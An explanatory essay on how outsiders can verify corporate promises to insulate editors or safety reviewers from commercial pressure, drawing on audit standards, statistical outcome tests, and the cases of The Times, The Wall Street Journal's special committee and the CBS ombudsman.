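# Can a Company's Promise to Insulate Its Editors or Safety Staff Be Verified?

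## What a promise of insulation is and what would count as checking it

Many companies promise that a group inside them will make decisions without regard to the company's commercial interests. Newspaper owners promise this about their newsrooms, and aircraft makers about the engineers who certify their designs. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make similar promises about the people who judge whether a model is safe to release. Such a group is an insulated function, and the promise is an independence commitment. A company may make this commitment in a press statement, a contract, a merger condition or a legal settlement, and sometimes a law imposes it. People outside the company rely on the group's judgement but mostly cannot watch the group work.

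In 1996, for example, *Kiplinger's Personal Finance* printed statements from editors at several American personal finance magazines that advertisers had no influence over what they published (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2005, *Do Ads Influence Editors?*). The magazines recommended mutual funds to their readers and sold advertising space to the companies that ran the funds. A reader considering one of those funds had good reason to ask whether the editors' statements were true. She could not have found out even by reading every issue, because praise given in return for advertising can look the same in print as praise given on merit.

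### Independence on paper and in practice

Auditors need outsiders to believe them, so they have had to define independence precisely. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, writes the standards that government auditors follow. The current version, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision*, took effect in December 2025 and divides independence into two parts. Independence of mind means that no outside influence compromises the auditor's professional judgement. Independence in appearance means that no circumstances would lead a "reasonable and informed third party" to conclude that something had compromised that judgement. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants, says that independence of mind "is not enough" and that an impartial observer must also be able to see the auditor as independent.

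Nobody can inspect a state of mind, so the profession regulates circumstances. For companies' promises, it helps to draw a slightly different distinction, between formal independence and independence in practice. Formal independence consists of what has been written down, such as reporting lines, appointment rules, budgets and powers. A group is independent in practice if its decisions go against the company's commercial interest when the group's own standards require it. Good character does not guarantee this. A reviewer of complete integrity is independent in mind, but if she never receives the alarming test results, her approvals will still serve the company's commercial interest.

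Political scientists make the same distinction when they study regulators. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti treat an agency's autonomy as something that statutes shape but do not fully determine.

### How commercial pressure reaches the group

GAO also lists the ways people pressure auditors and the safeguards auditors need against that pressure. Nearly all of it applies to a newsroom or a safety team.

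- Appointment and dismissal: management picks a head who is unlikely to object, or removes one who has.
- Pay: bonuses and promotions rise with the sales or launches that the group has to judge.
- Budget: the group lacks the staff or equipment for the checks its own standards call for.
- Information: other departments hold the data and pass on only part of it.
- Deadlines: a review that needs six weeks gets four days.
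- Scope of the job: management decides that the awkward question belongs to somebody else.
- Override: management hears the group's judgement and sets it aside.
- Abolition: management dissolves the group, or folds it into a department with sales targets.

An override requires a disagreement, which may leave a record that someone can find later. Most other channels of influence work earlier, often before the group has formed a view, so a company that uses them well will seldom need to overrule it. A claim that management has never overruled the group is therefore less reassuring than it sounds.

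Weingast and Moran made this argument in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) about Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that polices unfair business practices. Congress rarely held hearings on regulatory agencies and approved their budgets and appointments with little scrutiny, which commentators took as a sign that the agencies ran themselves. Weingast and Moran replied that Congress would behave the same way if it controlled the agencies very well, because officials who know they can be punished act so that they won't be. To tell the two explanations apart, they had to look at what the commission did. They found that between 1964 and 1976 its mix of cases changed with the politics of the Senate subcommittee that oversaw it. When the senators were more consumer-minded, a larger share of cases fell under the Truth-in-Lending Act. This is a correlation from one agency,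 and they concede that one agency does not settle the matter. But even without the statistics, a lack of visible intervention is consistent with both independence and effective control.

### Four kinds of evidence

Documents describing a company's structure are the easiest evidence to get. An outsider can read a charter or an organisation chart and learn who appoints the head of the editorial or safety group and who can remove her. This shows whether the group is formally independent. How much formal independence affects practice is an empirical question.

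In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) examined that question for political pressure at 87 regulatory agencies in 17 Western European countries. They scored each agency's statute on items such as the length of the head's term and the grounds for dismissal. They measured independence in practice indirectly, by how often a new head arrived within six months of a change of government and how fast heads turned over in general. The statute score had almost no raw correlation (0.03) with the combined measure of practice. After they controlled for the strength of the rule of law and the number of political actors who could block a government's moves, the statutes had a modest effect, much smaller than that of the rule of law. Hanretty and Koop are optimistic about this, because a legislature can rewrite a statute much more easily than it can improve a country's respect for law.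 The result suggests some caution about a company's promise, because a clause in a charter probably protects more where somebody enforces charters.

Their proxies also have a weakness, which they discuss. A head who keeps the job for fifteen years may be very independent or very obliging, and the length of her tenure doesn't show which. To argue that long-serving heads were not just obliging, they had to examine individual biographies.

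Records of decisions come closer to practice. They include minutes, approvals, refusals and the reasons people gave at the time. The most useful of these is recorded dissent, a written disagreement by a member of a reviewing body that stays with the decision and that people outside the body can read. Records leave out whatever people settled informally before the meeting. Because the records belong to the company, it also has a large say in what its staff write down and what outsiders see.

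Staff know what is said in the corridor, which is the case for interviewing and surveying them, but people keep quiet. In research that NYU Stern's *Research in the News* describes, most of 40 employees at knowledge companies had concerns, some about ethics, that they had not raised with their supervisors. The third most common reason was that speaking up would make no difference. SIOP, the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, cites some evidence that this sense of futility is more common than fear. If so, a ban on retaliation (a penalty in pay, rank, duties or employment for raising a concern or refusing an approval) deals with only part of the problem. Getting people to talk is also hard. Montgomery, Lainidi and Johnson (2023), in *Employee silence in health care*, report disappointing results from hospital programmes that tried, and blame a professional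 culture that does not support speaking up. Even candid staff can be wrong about themselves, as when an editor sincerely believes that advertisers do not sway her but they do.

An outcome test checks statistically whether a group's decisions differ when the firm's money is at stake, so it doesn't rely on anyone's word. Reuter and Zitzewitz ran one on the editors' claim, using data from 1997 to 2002. They tested whether a publication was more likely to recommend a fund if the fund's parent company had advertised in it over the previous twelve months. They controlled for things an honest editor might care about, including past returns, fees, size and ratings from the research firm Morningstar. In all three magazines they studied, advertisers' funds got more favourable mentions than those factors predicted. At *Money*, an extra $1 million of advertising was associated with a rise of 0.2 percentage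 points in each fund's chance of a favourable mention, which was typically 0.5%. They found no such link at the *New York Times* or the *Wall Street Journal*, where fund companies supplied less than 4% of advertising revenue, compared with 15% to 28% at the magazines.

Good funds may both advertise more and deserve more praise. This is a real concern, because *Consumer Reports*, which accepts no advertising, also tended to recommend funds from companies that advertised heavily. Reuter and Zitzewitz addressed it by holding each company's total advertising constant, which leaves only the effect of advertising in the particular magazine. Some unmeasured difference between funds could still remain. The researchers also had too little data to test whether the magazines chose which categories of fund to write about with advertisers in mind, and a test with too little data will usually miss an effect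 even if one exists.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, explain how comparing either decisions or their results can mislead. They call a comparison of decision rates, like the one at the magazines, a "benchmark test", and reserve "outcome test" for a comparison of how the approved cases later turn out. Benchmark tests go wrong when the analyst lacks information that the decision-makers had, and outcome tests can mislead when the groups differ in risk. In the paper's stylised example, a bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, regardless of group, yet 71% of borrowers in one group repay and only 64% in the other, because the applicants in the first group were safer to begin with. An analyst who looked only at repayment would wrongly conclude that the bank held the two groups to different standards.

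Their remedy, which can also be applied to a safety team, is to require both signs at once. Suppose the team approves a product whenever its estimate of the chance that the product is safe reaches some threshold *t*. If the team approves lucrative products more often than unprofitable ones, and the approved lucrative products also go wrong more often, then *t* is lower for the lucrative ones. Gaebler and Goel prove that this inference holds as long as the share of products that are lucrative only rises or only falls as the estimated chance of safety increases. Roughly, this means the team must find both kinds about equally hard to judge.

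The method was applied to 2.8 million police stops in California, and a safety team that rules on thirty launches a year produces far less data. A team that is equally lax about everything would also pass the test.

### Why a quiet record is ambiguous

If the files contain no objections, the group's standards may never have conflicted with the company's interests, or they may have conflicted and nobody dared to object or thought it worth the trouble.

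Executives tend to assume that few complaints mean few problems. The best evidence against taking this for granted comes from internal whistleblowing hotlines. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies with more reports faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. The researchers' earlier summary, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), reports that companies where hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years. Companies that encourage reports may simply be better run, so the hotlines may not have caused the difference. Still, a low number of complaints need not mean that a company has few problems. In an article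 on the site of NAVEX Global (2018), which sells such hotlines, the two researchers add that many executive teams had set a goal of zero reports. A company can reach that goal by not telling its employees that the hotline exists.

An invented example shows how much an outsider can learn from silence alone. A safety team reviews a company's launches and objects to 10% of them if it is insulated, or 2% if management has captured it. The outsider starts with a 50% belief in each possibility, then sees ten launches pass without an objection. The probability of that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, if the team is insulated, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if it is captured. Her belief that the team is insulated should fall to 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.82), or about 30%. After thirty launches without an objection, the two probabilities are about 4% and 55%, and her belief should be about 7%.

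A single objection would be substantial evidence that the team is insulated. On these numbers, an insulated team is five times as likely as a captured one to object to any given launch, and it would take about nineteen launches without an objection to cancel the effect of one objection.

Now suppose that every launch was safe. Neither team had anything to object to, so both would have stayed silent, and after thirty launches without an objection the outsider should still put the chance that the team is insulated at 50%. The figures of 10% and 2% depended on both the teams and how many launches deserved an objection. For example, one launch in ten might deserve an objection, with the insulated team objecting to all of those and the captured team to a fifth. If only one launch in a hundred deserves an objection, the rates drop to 1% and 0.2%, and thirty quiet launches lower her estimate only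 to about 44%. A strong team can also cause the silence, if engineers who expect a refusal fix their product before they submit it.

So the outsider needs to know how many launches should have drawn an objection, which she cannot learn by counting the objections made. Finding out is a job for a monitor, a person or body outside the group's chain of command who checks whether the company keeps its commitment. With enough access, a monitor can sample launches, read the test results the team had at the time, and judge which launches deserved a refusal, though her judgment may depend on who pays her. She can then compare those launches with the ones that drew recorded dissent, but the comparison is useful only if people can dissent without suffering for it. A company that knows outsiders are counting dissents can pad the count by tolerating a few objections to launches that nobody minds delaying,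 so the monitor also has to check what the company gave up because of each objection.

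## Boards that guard editors: The Times and The Wall Street Journal

In October 1980 the Thomson Organisation announced that it would close The Times and The Sunday Times the following March unless it found a buyer. Disputes with the print unions had caused the papers heavy losses. Thomson's preferred buyer was News International, Rupert Murdoch's British company, which already owned two mass-market papers, The Sun and the News of the World. A newspaper merger of this size normally had to go to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, then the competition authority. The trade secretary, John Biffen, could waive that step only if the papers were uneconomic and the matter was urgent.

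Murdoch's promises to leave the editors alone helped him avoid the investigation. *Media Policy*, a chapter in the report of the judge-led Leveson Inquiry into the British press, reconstructs the decision from government minutes. On 26 January 1981 Biffen told Murdoch that he favoured an investigation because it would defuse criticism. Later that day a committee of ministers concluded that the people demanding one mainly wanted more authority behind Murdoch's promises, and that Biffen could provide it by making the promises a condition of his consent. Biffen consented to the sale on those terms the next day. After that, the government could punish a breach of the promises but could no longer block the sale.

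### What the directors could do

The Times already had "independent national directors", eminent outsiders who sat on the board of its holding company. Murdoch's undertakings required a majority of them to agree before anyone could appoint or remove an editor. Times Newspapers Holdings' *The Future of Times Newspapers* (1981), the press statement that announced the undertakings, sets out the other terms. The editors would take no instructions from Murdoch or the management on the selection and balance of news, and they could publish news that hurt his commercial interests. Only an editor, or someone the editor had chosen, could give orders to journalists. The company's board kept control of the annual editorial budget.

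Biffen turned these promises into eight conditions and read them out in Parliament, in the debate recorded in Hansard as *Times Newspapers*. The number of independent directors would rise from four to six, and the existing ones would have to approve any newcomer. The independent directors would also settle disputes between an editor and the management.

Anyone knowingly involved in breaching a condition faced up to two years in prison, a fine or both, a penalty few independence commitments carry. But when an MP asked Biffen, the minister, how he would enforce the guarantees, he answered, according to Hansard, that enforcing the conditions in the company's articles, which included editorial independence, would fall essentially to the independent directors and a class of shareholders. Criminal sanctions would apply to the remaining conditions. The Leveson Inquiry read the law more broadly and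 concluded that a breach of any of the eight conditions could lead to prosecution.

Some MPs thought the directors' powers were too weak. John Smith, who led the opposition's case, pointed out that the directors had previously taken part in choosing an editor and would now only be able to reject the owner's choice. Jo Grimond, a trustee of The Guardian, said that its trustees appointed the editor themselves. He argued that a board with only a veto would find it hard to turn down a respectable candidate who was not the best one. Both objections were about appointing editors, but the first real test of the directors' powers came when an editor left.

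### Harold Evans leaves The Times

Murdoch made Harold Evans, the long-serving editor of The Sunday Times, editor of The Times in 1981. The paper's circulation was 6.7% higher in the second half of that year than in the same period of 1980, according to TIME's *Evans is out in London*. Evans had left the paper by March 1982.

The London Review of Books' *Cross Words* quotes an account of Evans's departure. The deputy editor, Charles Douglas-Home, and the managing editor offered their resignations. The company's chairman refused them, asked Evans to resign instead and appointed Douglas-Home in his place. Evans said for several days he was not resigning. On 15 March the paper confirmed that he had resigned, and the company asked the independent directors to approve his successor.

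While Evans was still holding out, Lord Robens, one of those directors, told reporters, "We cannot move until somebody presses the button" (The Press, *'Times' editor seeks directors meeting*, 1982). The owners could not dismiss Evans without the directors' approval, but the directors did not yet know whether he was resigning or appealing to them. Evans had contacted some of them and hoped to meet them all. He then resigned, which needed nobody's approval. TIME reported a settlement of about $450,000 and an agreement that was said to require his silence.

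Two weeks later an MP, John Fraser, told Biffen that this was constructive dismissal, in which an employer makes a job so intolerable that the employee has to leave. Biffen replied that nobody had broken any condition. He said Evans could have gone to the directors if he thought Murdoch was forcing him out, but "chose not to use" that mechanism (Hansard, 1982).

Evans and Murdoch gave the Leveson Inquiry conflicting evidence, as Ponsford (2012) reported in *Sir Harold Evans*. Evans testified that Murdoch kept summoning journalists behind Evans's back to tell them what the paper should be. He said that after he asked his staff for 25 redundancies, management went over his head and asked for 40. He attributed the quarrel to his refusal to support Margaret Thatcher's government unconditionally. Murdoch testified that he had never tried to influence the paper's editorials and had removed Evans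 because he heard that the staff were close to insurrection. The two resignation offers lend Murdoch's explanation some support. Murdoch also defended a proprietor's right to act in general, telling the Leveson Inquiry (2012) that if an editor is "sending a newspaper broke", the owner has a duty to the journalists and shareholders to step in.

Both accounts could be partly true, and the directors should have established what happened in 1982. Murdoch had bound himself not to give journalists instructions, so Evans was alleging clear breaches, and the board could have questioned the journalists concerned. But once Evans had settled, the board had no case to hear.

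The directors' consent did matter when the company did something that left written records. Earlier in 1982, the company had moved ownership of the two titles to its parent without asking the directors. Biffen had to answer questions about the transfer in the Commons, and Fraser later said that Murdoch had been forced to reverse it.

### A veto that worked, and the end of the undertakings

Thirty years later, another editor of The Times left in much the same way. In December 2012 James Harding told his staff that News Corporation, Murdoch's parent company, had made clear it wanted a new editor, and that he had "therefore agreed to stand down", the New Statesman reported. In *Sir Harold Evans* (Ponsford, 2013), Evans said he believed the company had asked the directors for approval only "after the deed".

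This time the directors refused to approve the replacement. The company wanted to move John Witherow from The Sunday Times to The Times and promote his deputy, Martin Ivens. Press Gazette, a trade publication, reported that the directors apparently feared a step towards merging the papers, which the undertakings forbade. The stand-off lasted nine months. By the directors' own account, in InPublishing's *Times and Sunday Times Editors confirmed*, they questioned management about the papers' finances, obtained new written assurances that the titles would stay separate, and interviewed both men again before approving them. They also said that staff could now bring concerns to them through the company's whistleblowing system.

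This refusal is better evidence of independence in practice than decades of consent. But it had only a modest effect on the company, since Witherow and Ivens did their new jobs as "acting" editors while it lasted, and Harding did not come back.

In 2019 the company, by then called News UK, asked to let the two papers share journalists. The culture secretary agreed, because the newspaper market had changed since 1981 and he did not expect sharing journalists to materially harm the public interest. But according to DCMS's *Notice of Acceptance on the Proposed Undertakings* (2019), he also found that the old arrangements "lacked clarity and certainty over roles and responsibilities", and he required changes. Under News UK's *Undertakings instead of conditions attached to the Secretary of State's consent*, directors could serve for at most nine years and had to report to the minister on compliance.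 News UK had to supply information the minister requested to establish a breach, except for legally or journalistically privileged material. The 1981 conditions, as Biffen read them out, had not included a duty to report.

The new terms were in force too briefly to leave much of a record. In February 2021 News UK asked the government to release it from the undertakings altogether, arguing that they disadvantaged it against competitors and that conditions in the industry and the pandemic had made them unnecessary. Ofcom, the media regulator, advised that releasing the company would raise no public interest concerns about accuracy, free expression or plurality. The culture secretary, Nadine Dorries, released it in February 2022. She told Parliament that the undertakings were "no longer appropriate or necessary" for their purpose, Press Gazette reported.

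Both editors and the independent directors had supported the application, according to the UK government's *Invitation to Comment*. The directors' support deserves some weight because they were arguing to abolish their own positions, although News UK collected and submitted the letters of support. The six directors then left. Press Gazette reported that News UK proposed a committee of at least three members to monitor and mediate disputes about independence, but the law no longer required one.

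### The Wall Street Journal's special committee

When News Corporation agreed to buy Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, in 2007, the sellers, the Bancroft family, asked for something similar and made a "special committee" a condition of the sale. Its five members included Louis Boccardi, a former head of the Associated Press, and Susan Phillips, a former business school dean. Each received $100,000 a year, according to Fox Business' *Dow Jones panel concerned about hacking scandal*. They could veto the hiring and firing of the top editors. Their charter also entitled them to see "all books, records, facilities, and personnel of the Company", a phrase two senators later quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Boxer, Rockefeller Call for Answers from Dow Jones Editorial Oversight Committee*.

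On paper, this committee could investigate without a complaint. But its powers came from a private agreement that had no minister's backing and carried no threat of prison.

News Corporation completed the purchase in December 2007. The Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned on 22 April 2008. The committee met him and company representatives that day, after the decision but before the public announcement. In a chronology quoted by Talking Biz News, its members said that learning of the decision so late "failed to meet the letter and the spirit of the agreement". They decided there was no practical way to "unresign" him, according to Poynter (2011), but promised to take a more active part in choosing his successor.

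According to WARC, a marketing news service, the committee also said it had satisfied itself that editorial integrity played no part in the departure, though it called the process "unacceptable". Les Hinton, the Journal's publisher, apologised. If the committee was right, the company had broken a procedural rule while making a legitimate change of editor. But Brauchli, who was best placed to contradict that finding, had just agreed to become an adviser to News Corporation.

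In a piece excerpted in Talking Biz News' *WSJ editorial oversight committee failed in first test* (2008), Dean Starkman, a former Journal reporter, argued that Brauchli's consent settled nothing because the committee owed its duties to the newspaper and its readers. He thought the arrival of a new publisher, Robert Thomson from The Times of London, had so visibly reduced the managing editor's authority that the committee should have acted before anyone resigned. A month later, in Columbia Journalism Review's *WSJ's Committee of the Absurd* (2008), he mocked the committee for waiting for a complaint that would never come.

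Poynter noted that by July 2011 the committee had made no public statement for three years. That month Hinton resigned over phone hacking at the British newspapers he had once run. A day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Panel Says No Evidence of Wrongdoing at Dow Jones* (2011), the committee said it had found no evidence of wrongdoing at The Wall Street Journal or Dow Jones. Senators Barbara Boxer and Jay Rockefeller welcomed its promise to make sure that nothing illegal had happened there, but were surprised that it seemed to be ruling out further investigation. The committee's finding is only as reliable as the search behind it, and a day is little time to search a company's books.

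### Why an editor takes the settlement

In all three departures the board could veto a dismissal, but the owner got a resignation instead. An editor under pressure has good reasons to resign. If she stays, certain that the directors will back her, she keeps her title, but the owner still sets her budget and may still be courting her deputy, and she gives up a settlement and perhaps a future job. If she is unsure of the directors, she has even more reason to resign. The veto therefore gives her something to bargain with, and the owner can pay her to leave. Readers also had an interest in the veto, but they gain nothing from the settlement.

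A board could do more if it had to approve resignations, or at least hear about them before anyone discussed terms. It would also have to speak to journalists regularly, and to departing editors before they agreed to stay silent. Even then, the owner could reasonably reply that companies replace editors for many reasons, and that a bad editor can always call her removal political.

### What the papers printed

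Outcome tests of the Journal's content are another way to check the new owner. Reuter and Zitzewitz's test used data from before the sale, so it describes the paper under the Bancrofts.

Allison Archer and Joshua Clinton studied the sale in *Changing Owners, Changing Content* (2018). Using 27 months of front-page stories and editorials, they compared the change at the Journal with the change at the New York Times. This controls for news that affects both papers equally, such as an election. Relative to the Times, the Journal published markedly more political coverage on its front page after the sale, but the amount of politics on its opinion pages did not change.

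The result suggests that the new owner affected what the newsroom covered, despite the committee. It does not show that he broke his promise, since an owner may decide to compete for general readers and an editor may agree with him. Only one paper changed hands, so the comparison also cannot separate Murdoch's influence from other changes specific to the Journal. A count of political stories also cannot show whether the paper dropped one that would have embarrassed News Corporation.

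Car recalls make it easier to judge what an independent newsroom would have done. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues examined how American newspapers covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Readers want more coverage of a recall than carmakers do, so a paper that plays down its advertisers' recalls is unlikely to be doing it to please readers. The researchers found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

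That evidence is about newspapers in general, so it cannot show whether money influenced any particular paper. It also does not show how money affected coverage. An advertising manager may have called the newsroom, or a reporter may have guessed that nobody wanted the story and never proposed it. A board with a veto over dismissals would probably not hear about either.

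## The CBS ombudsman and the dissent at the US broadcasting regulator

The boards at The Times and The Wall Street Journal existed to protect editors from an owner. In July 2025 the incoming owner of CBS instead promised an ombudsman who would take complaints about the network's journalists to the company's president.

Skydance, a film studio run by David Ellison, had agreed to pay $8 billion for Paramount, the parent company of CBS. The sale needed the consent of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting, because CBS owns licensed television stations. President Trump was suing Paramount over how the CBS programme 60 Minutes had edited an interview with Kamala Harris, his opponent in the 2024 election. Brendan Carr, whom Trump had appointed to lead the FCC, was investigating a complaint about the same interview. CBS argued that Trump's claims had no merit,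 but in early July Paramount agreed to pay $16 million towards his future presidential library and legal fees, without apologising, Fortune (2025) reported.

### What Skydance promised

On 22 July Skydance's general counsel sent Carr two letters. In one, the company promised to end diversity programmes at Paramount. In the other, quoted in TheWrap's *Skydance to Eliminate DEI at Paramount, Appoint CBS News Ombudsman*, it promised a "comprehensive review of CBS", programming with a range of political viewpoints, and an ombudsman for at least two years. The ombudsman would report to Jeff Shell, Paramount's incoming president, and the two would review "any complaints of bias or other concerns" about CBS News.

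The FCC approved the sale two days later. Its order, *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Paramount Global* (2025), covers the ombudsman in one sentence. It sets no qualifications for the job and does not protect the ombudsman from dismissal or require him to publish anything.

The Center for American Rights, the law firm behind the complaint about the Harris interview, had asked the FCC to attach conditions about bias. In January 2025 the companies replied that any condition about viewpoints would amount to an attack on the First Amendment, which protects the press from government control. The Center then suggested, among other steps, an independent ombudsman or board with reliable funding, clear complaint procedures and "real power". By July Skydance had dropped its objection and offered an ombudsman, but without the independence or power the Center had proposed.

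### What anyone can enforce

The FCC counts a benefit of a merger only if it is verifiable, and it discussed the ombudsman among the benefits. But the order is unclear about whether the promise binds the company. In the conclusion, the FCC approves the sale "subject to the commitments contained herein", but in a footnote about another request it explains that the approval "is not conditional". If the FCC cited the conclusion to argue that Paramount had broken the terms of the approval, Paramount could cite the footnote to argue that the approval had no terms. The order sets no penalty for a breach.

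The FCC had made a company's promise checkable before. When the cable company Comcast took control of NBC in 2011, it promised 1,000 extra hours of local news a year. The FCC made that promise a condition of the deal and required Comcast to file, and post online, quarterly reports giving the number, nature and length of the programmes.

Carr said in an interview that the ombudsman arrangement was "not direct regulation by the FCC" (Communications Daily, *Carr Defends Skydance/Paramount Conditions in PBS Interview*, 2025). CBS would deal with problems first, and the FCC would look at any complaint of news distortion that reached it. According to Bryant (2026), in *Freedom of the Press Foundation Slams 'Worthless' CBS-CNN Paramount Settlement Details*, Carr would reportedly treat a breach of promises to the agency as a false statement to the government. A breach of the ombudsman promise would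 be hard to prove. Leaving the post empty would have been an obvious breach, but Paramount filled it, and an ombudsman who did very little would probably satisfy the wording.

### What the NBC ombudsman was for

To support the idea, the FCC cited an ombudsman at NBC. General Electric (GE), an industrial conglomerate, bought NBC in 1986, adopted a policy that the network could report on GE without interference, and appointed an ombudsman to help uphold it. Comcast offered to keep both the policy and the ombudsman, and in 2011 the FCC made that commitment an express condition of its approval of the Comcast-NBC deal.

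Greenlining, an advocacy group, had asked what authority this ombudsman would have, how long he would serve and whether Comcast could remove him without cause. The FCC required nothing further, because nobody had offered evidence that GE's system had failed.

In 2025 the FCC overstated its earlier decision when it described that decision as "finding such a mechanism effective in preventing editorial bias" at NBC. The paragraph it cited only reports the companies' own account of their policy, and three paragraphs later the FCC concluded that no one had shown a failure. Outsiders would have struggled to show one because the ombudsman worked inside the company.

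The NBC ombudsman was also meant to protect journalists from the owner, because the FCC was worried in 2011 about "undue corporate influence" on the news, while the CBS ombudsman was meant to protect viewers from biased journalists and would send his reports to the owner's president. Only the NBC arrangement was a commitment to editorial independence, and the CBS one could give management another reason to intervene in the newsroom.

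A PBS interviewer raised this difference with Carr and asked whether the CBS arrangement threatened press freedom. Carr said it did not, and that he hoped any correction would happen inside the company.

### The 2–1 vote

Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, voted against the sale. In her dissent, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2025), she accused the agency of using its power to press Paramount into settling a private lawsuit, and of violating the First Amendment by imposing "never-before-seen controls over newsroom decisions and editorial judgment".

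The timing supports her first charge, since the settlement, the letters and the approval all came within a month. But her statement cites no document or testimony showing that anyone at the FCC asked for the settlement. Her second charge overstates the role of the ombudsman, who on paper controls nothing. It is more persuasive as a point about bargaining, because a company that needs a licence transfer from an agency investigating its journalism may volunteer things that the agency could not lawfully order.

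Carr argued in the FCC's announcement (2025) that Americans no longer trusted the national news media to report fairly, and that Skydance's commitments, "if implemented", would begin to win that trust back. He also stressed that the company had proposed the ombudsman and would run the process itself. This answers part of Gomez's objection, because an ombudsman who reported to the FCC would have threatened press freedom much more. But what the companies had told the FCC in January makes it harder to accept that the offer was voluntary. The third commissioner, Olivia Trusty, voted with Carr and called the deal the "free market at work", TheWrap reported.

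The FCC published Gomez's dissent with its order. The majority mentioned Trump's lawsuit only when rejecting an objector's motions, and called it unrelated to the review. In the majority's account, Skydance volunteered some commitments. The public learned from the dissent that one of the three commissioners who decided the case believed the agency had extracted concessions, and reporters learned what to investigate.

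There might have been no dissent if the FCC had approved the Paramount deal without a vote of the commissioners. Gomez wrote that after earlier deals with the phone companies Verizon and T-Mobile, she had pressed for a full vote on Paramount, and that the FCC's leadership eventually agreed.

Her dissent could not stop the sale, which closed on 7 August. That day she called the new company "born in shame" in another statement, *Commissioner Gomez on Closing of Paramount-Skydance Merger* (Gomez, 2025). The dissent also could not give her or anyone else access to the complaints the ombudsman would receive.

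### An ombudsman who publishes nothing

In September 2025 Paramount gave the ombudsman job to Kenneth Weinstein, a former head of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. He had little background in journalism and had donated to Republicans, according to *CBS News’ new ombudsman has background and duties that differ* (Bauder, 2025). He had also served with Shell, his new boss, on the board of the federal agency that oversees Voice of America.

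*CBS News hired an independent watchdog. What's he doing?* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, described the ombudsman's first nine months. He had made no public statement about the network's coverage, and three employees said he had sent no guidance to the whole staff. Two people said he had told employees he was scheduled to work one day a month, though one of the two added that he answered queries at other times. Paramount replied that he had independently assessed the issues brought to him and discussed them with executives "when appropriate".

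Both descriptions could be accurate. Weinstein may have dealt with complaints in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether he did. Paramount could settle much of the question by publishing how many complaints he received, how many he upheld and what changed as a result, without naming the complainants.

One complaint is public because the Democratic congressman who made it released it. Raskin (2025) wrote to Weinstein in December 2025, alleging that Trump had improperly influenced the editing of his own 60 Minutes interview. Paramount's general counsel replied instead of Weinstein and said that CBS had cut the interview for length.

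By then Ellison had chosen Bari Weiss, the founder of the news and opinion site The Free Press, as CBS's new editor-in-chief. She argued that the network was losing its audience partly because trust in mainstream media had collapsed, and hired 18 commentators to broaden the range of voices, as KIOS's *After rocky start, Bari Weiss plans cuts, adds commentators at CBS News* (2026) reported. Some CBS journalists welcomed her, but others accused her of political interference, which CBS News denied.

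In December 2025 Weiss pulled a 60 Minutes report called "Inside CECOT" hours before it was due to air. Its correspondent, Sharyn Alfonsi, said publicly that the decision was political. The report aired later. In *When the Watchdog Doesn't Bark*, Alfonsi says Weinstein never contacted her about it. She does not say whether she filed a complaint, but the dispute was highly visible.

Alfonsi was one of three 60 Minutes correspondents who had accused Weiss of political bias and were off the programme by June 2026. Another was Scott Pelley, who had reported on two killings by immigration agents in Minneapolis. In an interview summarised in The Week's *Pelley*, he said that after his report had final approval, Weiss emailed his boss to ask, "Can we make the protesters look more violent?" A CBS spokesperson said Weiss's suggestions had no political motive and were meant to make the report "strong,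 fair and accurate". An ombudsman with access to the emails and the footage could have compared them and published a finding. Carr replied "I don't think so" when a CNN anchor asked him whether Weinstein should look into the correspondents' complaints.

Another dispute followed in October 2026, over Lesley Stahl's report on Israeli settlers in the West Bank. Salon's *Bari Weiss' pro-MAGA CBS News pivot is falling flat* (2026), an opinion piece, cites the media newsletter Status, which reported contentious screenings and said that Stahl had privately raised the idea of quitting. CBS called this a "ludicrous, twisted narrative" and said Stahl's report had received far fewer edits than most. It aired, which is some evidence that a correspondent could still get a contested story broadcast, but viewers cannot know what the editing removed.

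### Reporting to the owner or to the government

Weinstein takes his concerns to Paramount's executives, who decide whether to raise them with CBS News. That might work for a viewer who thinks a reporter got a fact wrong, but it works badly for a reporter who thinks management has interfered, because her complaint goes to the people who chose the editor she is complaining about. Even a conscientious ombudsman could do little if the executives ignored him.

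Having the CBS ombudsman report to the FCC, an obvious remedy, could have made matters worse, because a file of complaints about individual stories would have given the agency more ways to put pressure on the network. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Carr reinstated complaints against three news outlets in January 2025. The FCC kept its news distortion case against CBS open even as it approved the sale. Brookings argues that an executive order has also ended the agency's independence from the president.

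The regulator's power also changes what is in the owner's commercial interest. Paramount later bid for Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, in a deal worth about $111 billion, and in September 2026 the FCC approved the deal's foreign investment structure. A company that needs such approval could lose money by broadcasting a story that angers the administration. Critics say this explains the changes at CBS. Weiss rejects the accusation, and her argument about lost trust would be a reason for change under any government. Without records of particular editing decisions, it is hard to tell the two motives apart.

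An ombudsman could avoid both problems by publishing findings directly. The handbook of the profession's international association says ombudsmen should report to the public, usually in a weekly column. National Public Radio still has a public editor. She is also a senior vice president at the Poynter Institute, a journalism centre (Michigan Public, 2025), so she has a position outside the organisation she criticises.

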